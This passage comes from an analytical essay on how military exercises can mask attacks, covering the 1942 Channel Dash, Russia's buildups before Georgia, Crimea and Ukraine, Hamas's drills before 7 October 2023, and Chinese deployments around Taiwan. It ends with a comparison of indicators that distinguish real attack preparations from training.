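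The jamming explains only part of the escape. The ships left Brest at 22:45 on 11 February, and the British did not identify them until after eleven the next morning. *The Struggle at Sea*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, shows that the night air patrols were at fault for most of that time. One aircraft came within radar range of the ships, but its operator saw nothing. A second went home with a broken radar, and nobody sent a replacement. A third turned back early because forecasters expected fog.

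Heavy jamming began at about 9:20 a.m. According to McMurtrie's *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped* (1946), the official inquiry found that the British missed its significance for about two hours. In the official history's more favorable account of the radar staff, an hour of jamming, together with radar echoes from two large ships, led fighter controllers to send out another reconnaissance flight.

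Radar stations had also been tracking the German fighters circling above the ships, and controllers took them for aircraft on a rescue mission. Bill Igoe, the controller at Biggin Hill, noticed that the plots were moving at 25 knots. That was too fast for a merchant convoy and far too slow for rescue aircraft, but about right for battleships. He was judging the plots by how fast ships and aircraft travel, and two weeks of jamming could not change that standard.

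### Exercises before Georgia and Crimea

Russia's exercises before its wars in Georgia and Crimea worked differently from the method it used in 2022, although they are often treated as early versions of it.

According to Kofman's *Russian Performance in the Russo-Georgian War Revisited* (2018), the Russian army held large exercises in 2006, 2007 and 2008 to practise reinforcing its peacekeepers in Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The last, Kavkaz-2008, began on 15 July with 8,000 personnel and about 700 pieces of hardware. Civil Georgia's *Russian Military Practices Peace Enforcement in Conflict Zones* (2008) gives its official purpose as preparing for terrorism, and for "peace enforcement" in the two regions. Also on 15 July, about 2,000 soldiers, mainly American and Georgian, began a separate exercise outside Tbilisi. Georgia's foreign ministry protested on 16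 July that the Russian exercise continued an aggressive policy.

Most of the Russian troops returned to their bases on 2 August, but two battalion tactical groups stayed near the border. (A battalion tactical group is a battalion with its own tanks, artillery and support, usually 600 to 1,000 soldiers.) On the night of 7 August, Georgia launched a large attack on South Ossetia, and both groups drove south within hours.

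The rest of the Russian army was slower. Wolfgang Richter, a German colonel who advised the European Union's inquiry into the war, writes in *The EU Investigation Report on the August 2008 War* (Halbach, Richter and colleagues, 2009) that Russian forces needed more than two days to match the roughly 12,000 troops Georgia had sent. Kofman adds that the attack caught Moscow off guard and that the Russian general staff's operations directorate was moving offices at the time. The RAND study by Garrett and colleagues lists Kavkaz 2008 among exercises that hid troop movements before a war, but the exercise did so only on a small scale. It was mainly a rehearsal, after which a few units stayed behind.

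RUSI's *Understanding Russia's Great Games* explains that Russia routinely holds combat-readiness inspections as well as annual exercises. The inspections can come without notice rather than on a familiar schedule. On 26 February 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered one for some 150,000 personnel in western and central Russia. The next morning, armed men in unmarked uniforms seized the parliament of Crimea, which was then under Ukrainian control. Most of the troops under inspection had nothing to do with Crimea, but foreign analysts had to follow all their movements at once and consider a possible threat to the rest of Ukraine. Russia took Crimea within weeks, too quickly for observers to gradually change their idea of normal activity.

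Russian troop surges on Ukraine's borders became an annual event after 2014, according to McDermott (2022) in *Russia's Military Exercise in Belarus Prepares for War*. So by 2021, an observer could reasonably expect Russian troops to arrive near Ukraine at some point in the year and then leave.

### From spring 2021 to the invasion

The dates and counts in the table come from *When Russia Went to War* (Muzyka, 2022), a review of the buildup by a defence analyst who had tracked it from public sources.

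| Period | Movement | Russian forces near Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2021 | None unusual | 20–25 battalion tactical groups |
| From March 2021 | 41st Army from Siberia to Pogonovo, south of Voronezh; 58th Army equipment to Crimea | Higher |
| September 2021 | Part of the 41st Army from Pogonovo to Mulino, far from Ukraine, for Zapad-2021 | No further increase |
| October–December 2021 | 41st Army to Yelnya, making room for the 1st Guards Tank Army; 6th Army to Kursk | Rising quickly |
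| End of January 2022 | Units from Russia's far east arriving in Belarus | Four to five times the level before March 2021 |
| February 2022 | Allied Resolve in Belarus; forces elsewhere moving towards the border | 100–120 groups, 20–25 of them in Belarus |

The spring deployment was the largest in the history of Russia's modern armed forces. In April the European Union's foreign policy chief said there were more than 100,000 Russian troops around Ukraine. On 22 April Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, declared the exercise over and ordered the troops back to their bases by 1 May. But he told the 41st Army to leave its equipment at Pogonovo, ready for the large exercise planned for September. The planned exercise gave Russia a reason to leave in place the tanks and guns it had moved towards Ukraine for the spring one. Moving heavy equipment is the slow part of a deployment, while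 the crews can follow by train or aircraft in a few days.

Zapad-2021 (*zapad* means "west") ran from 10 to 16 September. It was probably the largest command and staff exercise in western Russia since the Soviet Union broke up, according to the Estonian analysis *Defending the Union. Zapad-2021* (ICDS, 2021). The series had grown over time. RUSI gives about 60,000 participants for 2013, a Western estimate of 65,000 to 70,000 for 2017, and 200,000 for 2021. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since Russia declared only 12,700 in 2017, and the total for any year depends on how many smaller exercises it includes. Still, anyone who judged what was normal by the latest Zapad would have found an exercise of 100,000 troops less remarkable after September 2021 than before.

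Russian forces near Ukraine began growing again in October. CISAC's *Is Russia preparing for war?* (2021) reports that about 100,000 Russian troops were near the border late in the year, and that Moscow said they were on routine exercises. Routine exercises could not easily explain why Russia also formed a new infantry regiment at Valuyki, close to the border, with equipment from storage. Muzyka considers this a key sign that Russia meant to fight.

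Allied Resolve, the exercise in Belarus, was not routine. It was the first joint exercise of its size that Russia and Belarus had held in winter, according to PISM's *Before the Invasion* (2022), a Polish analysis. On 29 December Putin said publicly that it would take place in February or March, on a date the military had yet to choose. By late January up to 200 trains had carried Russian forces into Belarus, some from as far away as the Pacific coast. NATO estimated their strength at 30,000 troops. After a month of readiness checks, the main phase ran from 10 to 20 February. When it ended, Putin and Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, announced that the troops would stay because of tension in the region. On 24 February they crossed into Ukraine, heading for Kyiv.

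### One buildup or several

Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Allied Resolve 2022* (2022) argued shortly before the invasion that what observers counted as separate spring and winter buildups was "one continuous buildup", which slowed before Zapad-2021 and then resumed, with much of the spring equipment still in place. A week earlier, in the same publication, McDermott had described the spring deployment, Zapad-2021 and Allied Resolve as a connected series. He thought the general staff had probably received orders by September 2020 to prepare for a war with Ukraine, because an exercise like Zapad takes a year to plan and this one, in his view, rehearsed such a war.

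The equipment is good evidence that the later buildup grew out of the earlier one. It is weaker evidence of a single plan, because a government can leave tanks near a border without having decided how to use them. Muzyka writes that the goal of the spring deployment was unclear to Western observers at the time. He thinks it highly likely that Moscow had developed invasion plans by September, and that some of the units involved practiced working together during Zapad. Those units included the airborne and special forces that later attacked Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv. But he notes that the exercise's main events took place far from Ukraine and that the equipment in Crimea played no part in them.

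Zapad-2021's scenario doesn't fit McDermott's argument well. RUSI describes an invasion of Belarus by three states resembling Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, which Russian forces slowed and then drove back. The exercise trained them to defend friendly ground against an advancing enemy, and RUSI thinks this partly explains why they attacked so badly in 2022. According to PISM, a country that stood for Ukraine appeared only in the scenario for Allied Resolve. Zapad's scenario suggests that the exercise also served its stated purpose, and it leaves little support for dating the plan to 2020. But scenarios are partly for show, so this doesn't prove that Zapad had no connection with the invasion.

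Putin was vague in December about the date of Allied Resolve, which also counts against the idea that the timetable was fixed long in advance. McDermott himself suggested that the date, settled only in mid-January, might reflect a change in Russia's war plans.

Russia most likely built up its forces continuously, though not necessarily with the same intention throughout. Each stage made the next one easier, whether or not anyone in Moscow had planned it that way in March 2021. The tanks at Pogonovo shortened the warning time in either case, so the difference matters less to a defender.

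### Whether the slow pace deceived anyone

Muzyka thinks Moscow stretched the buildup over eleven months so that each change would look small, probably to lull Ukraine and the West. His best evidence is that Russia could move much faster. It brought 70 per cent of the land forces of its Eastern Military District to Belarus in a month, and he estimates that it could have assembled a force the size of the entire buildup in about two. But a leadership that was still undecided would also have moved slowly. The buildup jumped in the spring, paused for about six months and then grew much more from October, so it wasn't especially gradual. Even an analyst who had accepted the summer level as normal would have seen the forces multiply over the winter.

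Muzyka kept the level before March 2021 as his baseline and warned in late November that an attack was a real possibility. In early December the press reported a US intelligence assessment that Russia might be preparing as many as 175,000 troops for an offensive, and the US government warned publicly of an attack over the winter. The British radar operators of 1942 had little except memory for judging how much noise was normal, whereas anyone with dated satellite photographs can compare a training ground this week with the same ground a year before. A gradual shift in what seems normal is much less dangerous to a defender who keeps and checks such records.

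The exercises hid very little of the buildup. On 16 February, the Atlantic Council's *Russia Crisis Military Assessment* (2022), written mostly by serving US officers, listed the ammunition, repair units, field hospitals and blood supplies already in place and concluded that Russia had essentially finished preparing for a large offensive.

### What the exercises still supplied

Allied Resolve gave Russian troops a lawful reason to be in Belarus, though not to attack Ukraine from there. A government may invite foreign soldiers to train on its territory, and according to the Kremlin's record of the December meeting, the exercise was Lukashenko's idea. Unlike Czechoslovakia, which hosted the 1968 exercise and was its intended victim, Belarus was the attacker's ally, and it gave Russia a starting point much closer to Kyiv than most of Russia's own border. Belarus might have agreed to host the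 troops openly without an exercise, but its constitution still committed it to seek neutrality, and the referendum that removed the commitment was not due until 27 February. A temporary exercise avoided the question of whether hosting the troops was consistent with that commitment.

The exercise also explained the presence of much of what an invasion from Belarus would need. Units from the far east set up mobile command posts there and linked them in a single network by secure radio and video. A supply brigade and long-range air-defence missiles came with them. The Russian defence ministry announced some of this. Outside inspectors could not check, because Russia had suspended arms-control inspections until 28 February, citing COVID-19.

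Observers were unsure how Russia would use this force. Eurasia Daily Monitor suggested that the troops in Belarus might attack southwards or might be there to draw attention away from the larger force elsewhere. Ukraine kept many of its strongest brigades in the east, facing the Donbas, and had few regular units north of Kyiv when the invasion began. The exercise may have contributed to that choice, but Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014 and had good reasons to defend it anyway.

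The date of the attack was the most useful thing Russia could still hide. The exercise gave it a reason to keep troops ready until 20 February, and it then extended the exercise. The Atlantic Council expected less than twelve hours of unambiguous warning because the clearest sign would be troops moving to their final positions, which it thought might already have begun. Western officials had told reporters that the attack might come on 16 February, and when it didn't, Russian officials mocked the warnings. Moscow also twice announced that troops were withdrawing, but the total near Ukraine kept rising because arrivals elsewhere outnumbered any departures.

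Moscow could deny throughout that it was threatening anyone. Even when people didn't believe the denial, it allowed Russia to negotiate while its forces moved, and it would have let Putin send them home without openly backing down. But Russia didn't try very hard to look harmless. According to PISM, it publicized its units' movements to increase public alarm in Ukraine and NATO countries. It also held naval and nuclear exercises at the same time. This was closer to a bluff than to cover, because governments that felt threatened were less likely to accept that the troops were only training.

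The claim that the troops were on an exercise may have worked best on Russia's own soldiers. Many of those Ukraine captured in the first days said they had believed it until shortly before they crossed the border. Prisoners have an obvious reason to say this, and these are scattered statements rather than a large set of interviews like Israel's with 4,000 Egyptian prisoners after the 1973 war. They are still plausible, because soldiers who expect to fight talk about it, and by 2022 they carried mobile phones, so telling them early could have exposed the plan.

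The exercise hid the planned invasion from the Russian soldiers who most needed to prepare for it, even while Washington was publishing estimates of their numbers. They had rehearsed a defensive campaign and then had hours to prepare for an offensive against a country that was expecting one. Egyptian soldiers who learned of their war on the morning of the attack were better prepared, because they had practised crossing the canal for years and knew their part in it. It is hard to tell how much the lack of preparation contributed to the Russian failure outside Kyiv, because corruption, poor planning and the false assumption that Ukraine would not resist also played a part.

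### Zapad-2025

If the invasion taught Russia's neighbours to distrust its exercises, they should have responded more strongly to the next Zapad, which ran from 12 to 16 September 2025. Poland closed its border with Belarus just before the exercise began and reopened it on 25 September. Its government announced that it would station up to 40,000 troops in the east of the country, and Poland and Lithuania held large exercises of their own. Belarus had tried to reassure them by saying that it would cut the number of participants on its territory by about half, from 13,000, and move the main events away from its western border. It also invited foreign observers, and American officers attended. Putin then said that 100,000 troops were taking part across all the training areas.

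This is weak evidence that tolerance had fallen since 2021. About twenty Russian drones had entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September, which would have alarmed Poland even without an exercise. Zapad had also aroused suspicion long before the invasion. ICDS observed in 2021 that it often prompted speculation about a hidden attack. That September, Poland cited the coming exercise and an influx of migrants when it declared a state of emergency along the Belarusian border.

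Most of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine in 2025, and officials in Poland and the Baltic states generally said an invasion under cover of Zapad was unlikely. Their governments took precautions anyway. Their estimate of the danger may have been no higher than in 2021, but they were willing to act on a smaller chance of attack, and they chose measures well short of full mobilization.

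## Rehearsal in plain view: Hamas before October 2023 and China around Taiwan

In an *open rehearsal*, a force practises the attack itself where the other side can watch, and repeats it until the practice seems routine. The force can then move quickly from practice to attack, because the same people already have the equipment, the skills and a reason to be near the border. Egypt's manoeuvres before 1973 were partly open rehearsals, since their scenario included crossing the Suez Canal. Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, went further. It built a mock Israeli town, filmed its fighters storming it, and published the film 25 days before they attacked actual Israeli towns.

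Unlike Moscow, which had to invent a purpose for its troops in 1968, Hamas never pretended that its drills were harmless. Israeli officers decided on their own that the drills were mostly for show.

### The drills in Gaza

Ismail Haniyeh, then the leader of Hamas, announced the first of four exercises called "Strong Pillar" on 29 December 2020, according to Israel National News. Ten armed Palestinian factions practised invading Israeli territory and set up a joint command centre. BBC News' *How Hamas built a force to attack Israel on 7 October* found that five of the groups that trained with Hamas later joined the attack. They had practised taking hostages, raiding compounds and breaching Israel's defences, and had posted the results on social media. One training site was less than a kilometre from the border barrier.

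The last exercise took place in September 2023. The Times of Israel's *Hamas led Israel to believe it planned attacks in West Bank* describes the film of it, in which fighters blow open a replica of the border gate, drive through in pickup trucks and clear the mock town building by building. They also destroy copies of the barrier's concrete towers and a communications antenna.

AP's *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack* (2023) reports that Hamas had held the exercise every December since 2020 but held it nearly four months earlier in 2023. Anyone tracking the dates could have noticed the change, but the new date had an ordinary explanation because it was the anniversary of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza. The mock town was also named after an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. An analyst quoted by AP thought Hamas wanted Israel to expect raids there, so the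 video may have misled Israel about where the attack would happen while showing fairly accurately how it would be carried out.

Most participants could not have revealed the plan. A Hamas source told The Irish Times (2023) that the 1,000 fighters deployed in the assault had trained without knowing the exact purpose, and that many Hamas leaders did not know about the plan either.

### What Israelis saw and reported

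Israel learned as early as 2018 that Hamas had a plan to invade. In 2022 Israel's military intelligence directorate obtained a detailed version, about 40 pages long, which the army called "Jericho Wall". According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), Hamas would attack on a Jewish holiday or the sabbath, use drones to disable cameras and communications, and then storm villages and army bases. The study, written for a US defence research institute, relies heavily on press reports.

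The army's border lookouts, mostly young women doing their military service, watched Gaza through cameras and sensors. They reported people in civilian clothes who came to the fence with maps, examined the ground and dug holes, once or twice a week at first, then daily, then almost constantly. In the last weeks before the attack, the lookouts also saw men in the uniforms of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, practise attacks on replicas of villages, observation posts and a tank. These drills took place almost daily, with growing numbers of people taking part. Superiors told one lookout that the Gazans at the fence were farmers, and a senior commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

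In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, reported that several of Hamas's Nukhba battalions were training twice a week, apparently for seizing Israeli villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A senior officer replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary" and that analysts had to distinguish what Hamas did for show from what was realistic. The senior officer accepted that the training was happening but disagreed about what it meant.

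Most senior officers who discussed "Jericho Wall" took it for a guide to building up Hamas's forces rather than a plan for immediate use, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings*. That was a reasonable reading of a document from 2018, when Hamas had not yet formed its Nukhba battalions. It became harder to defend with each drill, because repeated exercises make a force better able to attack, even when the lack of an attack may suggest that it doesn't want to.

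### What the inquiries found

On 7 October 2023 about 5,000 attackers crossed the border, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The army published its main inquiries in February 2025. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the inquiries judged the surprise worse than the one in 1973. One inquiry found that nobody, even at the lowest level of intelligence, had detected any sign of the attack in advance.

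That finding is hard to reconcile with the lookouts' reports, or with the inquiries' own count of at least ten warning signs in the previous two years. It may mean only that nobody predicted an attack on that particular day. In the CIA's terms, Israel had warning of war from its junior analysts but no warning of attack. However, Hanauer and Connell cite a Shin Bet informant in Gaza who said that Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Managers at the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, assumed that more intelligence would arrive if the report were true, and did not pass it to their superiors.

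Later reviews have mostly blamed how Israel handled information. According to Israel National News, a committee that examined the army's own investigations concluded that Israel had collected good intelligence before the attack. The committee listed the failure to engage with "Jericho Wall" as a separate cause. In remarks reported in July 2026, Roni Numa, the retired general leading a review of how the army treated the plan, blamed reliance on technology.

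Israel's low opinion of Hamas had also affected how it prepared its soldiers. Zitun reports that Southern Command's worst case was an infiltration by about 70 attackers at two places, while Ynet reports several dozen attackers at six to eight places. *IDF probe* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that an inquiry into the Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers died, found that the troops there had never practised against a large assault.

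### Used to the drills, or sure that Hamas was deterred

Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas had been deterred since the fighting of May 2021 and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. The English summary of the army's findings, reported in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), describes an assumption that Hamas neither wanted nor was preparing for a large war. This view rested on Hamas's losses in earlier fighting, the money Gazans earned working in Israel, and confidence in the border barrier, so Israelis could have reached it without watching Hamas's drills.

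Officers cited this belief when they dismissed the drills. In late September 2023 the commander of the Gaza Division asked for an analysis, which reported weekly exercises by six Hamas battalions. His intelligence officer played these down, arguing that Hamas would keep the peace because it benefited economically from calm, rather than that it was always holding exercises. That month the army also set up "red teams" to challenge the view that Hamas was deterred, but they largely agreed with it. The lookouts, who had seen more of the drills than anyone, became more worried rather than habituated, like the Israeli specialists in 1973.

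Routine mattered more on the night before the attack. Several hours beforehand, Israel noticed that Hamas members in Gaza were activating Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work across the border. The Shin Bet's inquiry found that the agency had discounted 45 activations because a similar number had occurred a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). Late that evening, intelligence officials reassured commanders that this had happened many times before, according to The Jerusalem Post's timeline. At 3:20 a.m. an aide called the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, and told him all intelligence officials agreed that Hamas was in "routine mode", according to Israel Hayom (2026).

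Hamas may have activated the earlier SIM cards for a real attack that it then postponed. Zitun writes that Hamas first planned to invade during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022, about a year before the October 2023 attack. If the activation was part of that plan, Israeli officials were reassured by an event that had nearly ended in an attack. The link is only inferred from the dates, and Ynet's account puts the cancelled attacks in the spring.

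The SIM cards were one of at least five warning signs that night, and officials found a plausible explanation for each, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Judging such signs one at a time can be a serious mistake. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 1,000, and each sign is twice as likely before an attack as at other times (both figures are invented). One sign raises the chance to 0.2 per cent, but five independent ones raise it to about 3 per cent. The signs in Gaza weren't independent, because a large drill could have produced several of them together. After years of drills, officials could explain all the signs that way.

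Even so, a drill was only one of three explanations that Southern Command considered at midnight. The others were a minor attack of an undefined kind and an infiltration by a few dozen fighters at most. Commanders did not reinforce the border even though two of the three possibilities were attacks. Their low estimate of what Hamas could do reassured them at least as much as the thought that it might be training.

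Knowing about the method did not protect Israel. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then a senior operations officer, concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised an attack as a drill or if Israel mistook its preparations for a reaction to a feared Israeli strike. By October 2023 he headed Southern Command. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, whose report Zitun repeats, Finkelman offered those two explanations for Hamas's behaviour in a call at 3 a.m. on the day of the attack.

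Hamas also used a non-military routine as cover. In the month before the attack, it revived the protests at the border fence, which Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* describes as a deception. The army later found that demonstrators had given cover to people placing explosives along the barrier. The border then went quiet for 24 hours, and intelligence officers did not find that suspicious either.

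An hour's warning might have saved many lives. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said it would have let him get his soldiers out of their quarters, equip them and alert the villages' own guards. A 3 per cent chance of a massacre would easily have justified these small precautions. But the people most likely to call for them had learned that they could be punished for raising the alarm, and in 2026 lookouts and others still feared doing so, according to testimony collected by the October Council, an Israeli campaign group.

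### The growth of Chinese activity around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, and has never ruled out taking it by force. Chinese forces hold exercises around the island throughout the year. No attack has followed, so nobody can yet tell whether the exercises will serve as cover for one. They may be training, intimidation, preparation for war or all three.

Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 380 Chinese military flights into the island's air defence identification zone in 2020, roughly 960 in 2021, 1,700 in 2022 and more than 3,000 in 2024. Taiwan's military monitors aircraft in this zone, which extends well beyond the island's airspace. Chinese aircraft also began crossing the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, more often. They had crossed it only a handful of times between the 1990s and August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then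 speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, according to The Daily Signal's *Countdown to 2027*. In November 2026 alone they crossed it 137 times.

The growth in flights has not continued. Monthly figures in Connell (2026), *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, add up to 2,558 Chinese flights around Taiwan in the first eleven months of 2026, including those that stayed outside the zone. November's total of 294 was the highest of the year but well below the totals for November 2025 (402) and November 2024 (420). CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* attributed a small decline in late 2025 to a temporary, tactical adjustment, but the decline has now lasted about a year.

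Air activity around Taiwan in November 2026 would have seemed fairly low compared with the previous two years, but extraordinary compared with 2019. Taiwan's defence ministry publishes daily counts, so either comparison is easy to make.

China has also held a series of large, better-publicized exercises. After Pelosi's visit it fired missiles and sent ships and aircraft all around the island. It then held Joint Sword in April 2023, Joint Sword-2024A and 2024B in May and October 2024, Strait Thunder-2025A in April 2025 and Justice Mission 2025 that December. Several followed events Beijing objected to, such as President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May 2024. Their names and occasions made these exercises easy to distinguish from routine flights and patrols.

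### The deployment without a name

In early November 2026, China massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the western Pacific and around Taiwan without announcing an exercise. A senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters that this was a larger naval deployment than Justice Mission 2025, and that the forces simulated attacks on cities and on other countries' militaries. The official also thought they were rehearsing a blockade of Taiwan. On 13 November, about 70 vessels were still west of the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines, according to the Reuters report *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

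The usual counts reflected little of the scale. Taiwan's defence ministry detected an average of fewer than eight Chinese navy ships a day in November, because most of the fleet was further out. The ministry counted the most aircraft, 49, on 2 November, a day when it reported no "joint combat readiness patrol", its term for the combined air and naval patrols that China sends several times a month.

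The surge may not have been a single exercise. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concludes that it was probably the result of several overlapping operations. The Taiwanese official saw coordination between fleets from three of China's regional commands, but spoke anonymously for a government that wants other countries to take the threat seriously. If this had been a named exercise, observers would at least have known which forces China considered part of it.

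An announcement also gives a defender dates to check. When Russia's exercise in Belarus reached its closing date in February 2022 and the troops stayed, everyone could see that something had changed. An unnamed deployment has no closing date, so its ships may leave after a week or stay for a month without contradicting anything Beijing has promised, and a defender has no obvious moment to stand down or become more worried. It is also harder to record which exercises ended quietly, since nobody agrees on when one began.

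China's silence may matter even more to governments further away. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that the silence appeared deliberate and allowed China to apply pressure without a diplomatic backlash. The Taiwanese official compared China to a robber who lets the bank teller see the gun in his coat but does nothing to set off the alarm. On that account, China would be bluffing Taiwan while hiding the threat from other governments. The silence worked imperfectly, because Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, posted a map of the ships online and the deployment became international news.

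Beijing says the aircraft carrier involved was on routine annual training not aimed at any country. Global Times' *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026), an editorial in a state-backed newspaper, argues that China's armed forces have no duty to announce exercises. It describes a shift from occasional, concentrated operations to a constant presence, and says that years of named exercises had let Taiwan's ruling party get used to a routine. The editorial is propaganda and doesn't reveal military plans, but a constant presence would give China a standing explanation for ships near Taiwan.

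### How Taiwan has responded

Unlike Israel in 2023, Taiwan's government doesn't believe its opponent is deterred. In October 2026 its defence ministry said it was watching for large Chinese exercises as the usual season for them approached. Taiwan has also changed how it trains. In June it held a five-day Immediate Combat Readiness Exercise, in which units practised moving quickly to a wartime footing. They took up tactical positions, guarded key infrastructure and tested their command and supply systems.

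*Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) reports that officials explained the drill by saying that frequent Chinese operations had blurred the line between peace and war, leaving the armed forces less time to respond in a crisis. Taiwan is therefore preparing to deploy with less warning. This makes more sense than mobilizing for every Chinese deployment, which would exhaust a much smaller military. But it helps only if someone gives the order to deploy, and before the Hamas attack, Israeli commanders spent hours discussing signs they had seen before.

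### Invasion and blockade

Hamas could rehearse nearly every part of its attack because the attack was small and its fighters already lived within a few kilometres of the border. To invade Taiwan, China would have to bring an army to the coast, supply it with ammunition, fuel and hospitals for a long campaign, load it onto ships and send it across a strait more than 100 kilometres wide. No drill around Taiwan has included these steps on a scale close to that required. Reports of the November deployment mention ships, aircraft and a missile launched from a submarine, but no army waiting to embark.

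This is a good reason to doubt that a familiar naval exercise could hide a full invasion, but it could still hide part of one. Warships already at sea could protect the crossing, and if other governments took them for another routine deployment, the army's preparations might attract less attention for a few days. China is also improving the forces it would need. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarizes a US assessment that China is still making progress towards its 2027 military goals, including capabilities for a war over Taiwan, despite purges of senior officers.

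A blockade is much closer to the Hamas case. China's navy, air force and coast guard already practise in the waters where they would enforce it. Ships on patrol could begin stopping merchant vessels with almost no further movement, so the first clear sign might be a radio message ordering a tanker to turn back.

China's coast guard could start with a partial blockade and call it law enforcement. Indo-Pacific Studies Center's *Chinese Military Power* (2026) suggested that China might be setting up a permanent coast guard patrol east of Taiwan, after vessels that had been there since 1 June were replaced on 4 July. It cautioned that a single rotation did not prove this. Connell's figures for November show patrols in Taiwan's eastern economic zone on only two days, the 12th and the 30th, which is evidence against a permanent patrol.

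Surprise would also help China less in a blockade than in an invasion. A blockade takes weeks or months to exhaust a country's supplies, and in that time Taiwan could ration fuel and other governments could send escorts or impose sanctions. China would have to keep enough ships at sea throughout, but the November deployment began to shrink within two weeks. A fleet that stayed at full strength for months, with replacements and supply ships arriving on schedule, would be better evidence that China could sustain a blockade than another brief deployment of 100 vessels.

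## Telling an exercise from an attack: revealing indicators and notification rules

A *discriminating* indicator is a step that an attack usually needs and an exercise seldom does, and that is hard to leave out or fake. Relief ships for a blockade are one example. The difficulty matters because an attacker who relies on cover would like to leave such steps out, and a leader who is bluffing would like to fake them.

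Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, argues that preparations for war differ from exercises above all because they are real, and so include steps an army hardly ever takes in peacetime. An army may rehearse parts of its mobilization plan, often on a small scale, but almost never the whole plan. She gives most weight to expensive and disruptive steps, such as calling up half a million reservists for extended service or starting a crash programme to build landing craft. A government that only wants to frighten a neighbour has cheaper ways to do so. But a state that fears being attacked may take the same steps, so they show that its leaders have made a serious decision, but not whether it is to attack or to defend.

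Suppose, with invented figures, that an army moves blood supplies to the front before 80 per cent of attacks and in 2 per cent of exercises. A defender who puts the chance of attack at 3.3 per cent, as in the earlier example after twenty quiet exercises, should raise it to 58 per cent on finding blood and lower it to 0.7 per cent on finding none. If the attacker hides the blood half the time, finding it still raises the estimate to 41 per cent, but finding none lowers it only to 2.1 per cent. A defender should therefore take a costly sign seriously when it appears, but shouldn't draw much comfort from its absence unless the attack would be impossible without it.

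Which steps are unusual depends on the army. Grabo thinks armed forces follow their own doctrine closely, so the analyst who knows the regulations will often notice a change first. For example, if a country holds reservists longer than the three months its law allows in peacetime, it may have passed a secret emergency decree. But an enemy can depart from doctrine. According to Copple, Israel's head of military intelligence watched Egyptian airfields in 1973 for the sweeping air campaign that Soviet-style doctrine required at the start of a war. Egypt had decided not to open with one because it expected to lose too many aircraft.

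### Six signs compared

The lead times below are rough, and an attacker in a hurry could shorten most of them.

| Sign | Usual lead time | Cost of leaving it out | Cost of faking it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live ammunition in combat quantities | Days to weeks | Very high, since the attack would stall | Moderate: transport, guards, accidents | Egypt, October 1973 |
| Blood and field hospitals | Days to weeks | High, unless leaders expect a short war | Moderate, and the blood may go to waste | Russia, February 2022 |
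| Troops staying past the announced end date | Days to weeks | The attack has to begin before that date | Moderate: keeping troops in the field | Russian troops in Belarus, February 2022 |
| Evacuated dependants | Days | Families remain in danger | High: disruption and public alarm | Soviet families in Egypt and Syria, October 1973 |
| Radio silence | Hours to days, longer at sea | The enemy may locate the force | Very low | Japanese carriers, 1941 |
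| Identification markings | Hours to days | Losses to friendly fire | Very low: paint | Allied aircraft, June 1944 |

Ammunition is the hardest of these to do without, but it's hard to identify from outside. Medical supplies are easier to recognize. Refrigerated red blood cells keep for about six weeks, so a government that sends large amounts to the front will soon have to use them, replace them or throw them away. But leaders who expect a quick victory may skimp on hospitals, and leaders who are bluffing have good reason to put some up where satellites can see them.

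Signs that take little effort to produce tend to come last. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, ground crews painted black and white stripes on thousands of Allied aircraft so that their own side wouldn't shoot them down. Anyone who saw the stripes and understood them would have had very little time to act. Armies also mark vehicles in exercises to tell the two teams apart.

Radio silence is easy to misread because it is an absence of signals. According to Copple, the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs about a week before Pearl Harbor. The carriers then crossed the Pacific in silence while stations ashore sent false messages. Edwin Layton, the US Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, assumed the carriers were still in home waters and didn't treat the missing traffic as a warning.

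Russian troops attacked from Belarus four days after their exercise was due to end. In 1968, Soviet troops stayed in Czechoslovakia past the end of their exercise, left, and came back weeks later. In both cases, the overstay was good evidence that the exercise had been cover for something, but a poor guide to when the attack would begin.

A defender who waits for markings and radio silence will be more certain that an attack is coming but will have only hours to respond. The expensive preparations come earlier, so they are the better basis for a decision that takes days to carry out, even though they will cause some false alarms.

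### Several channels and one baseline

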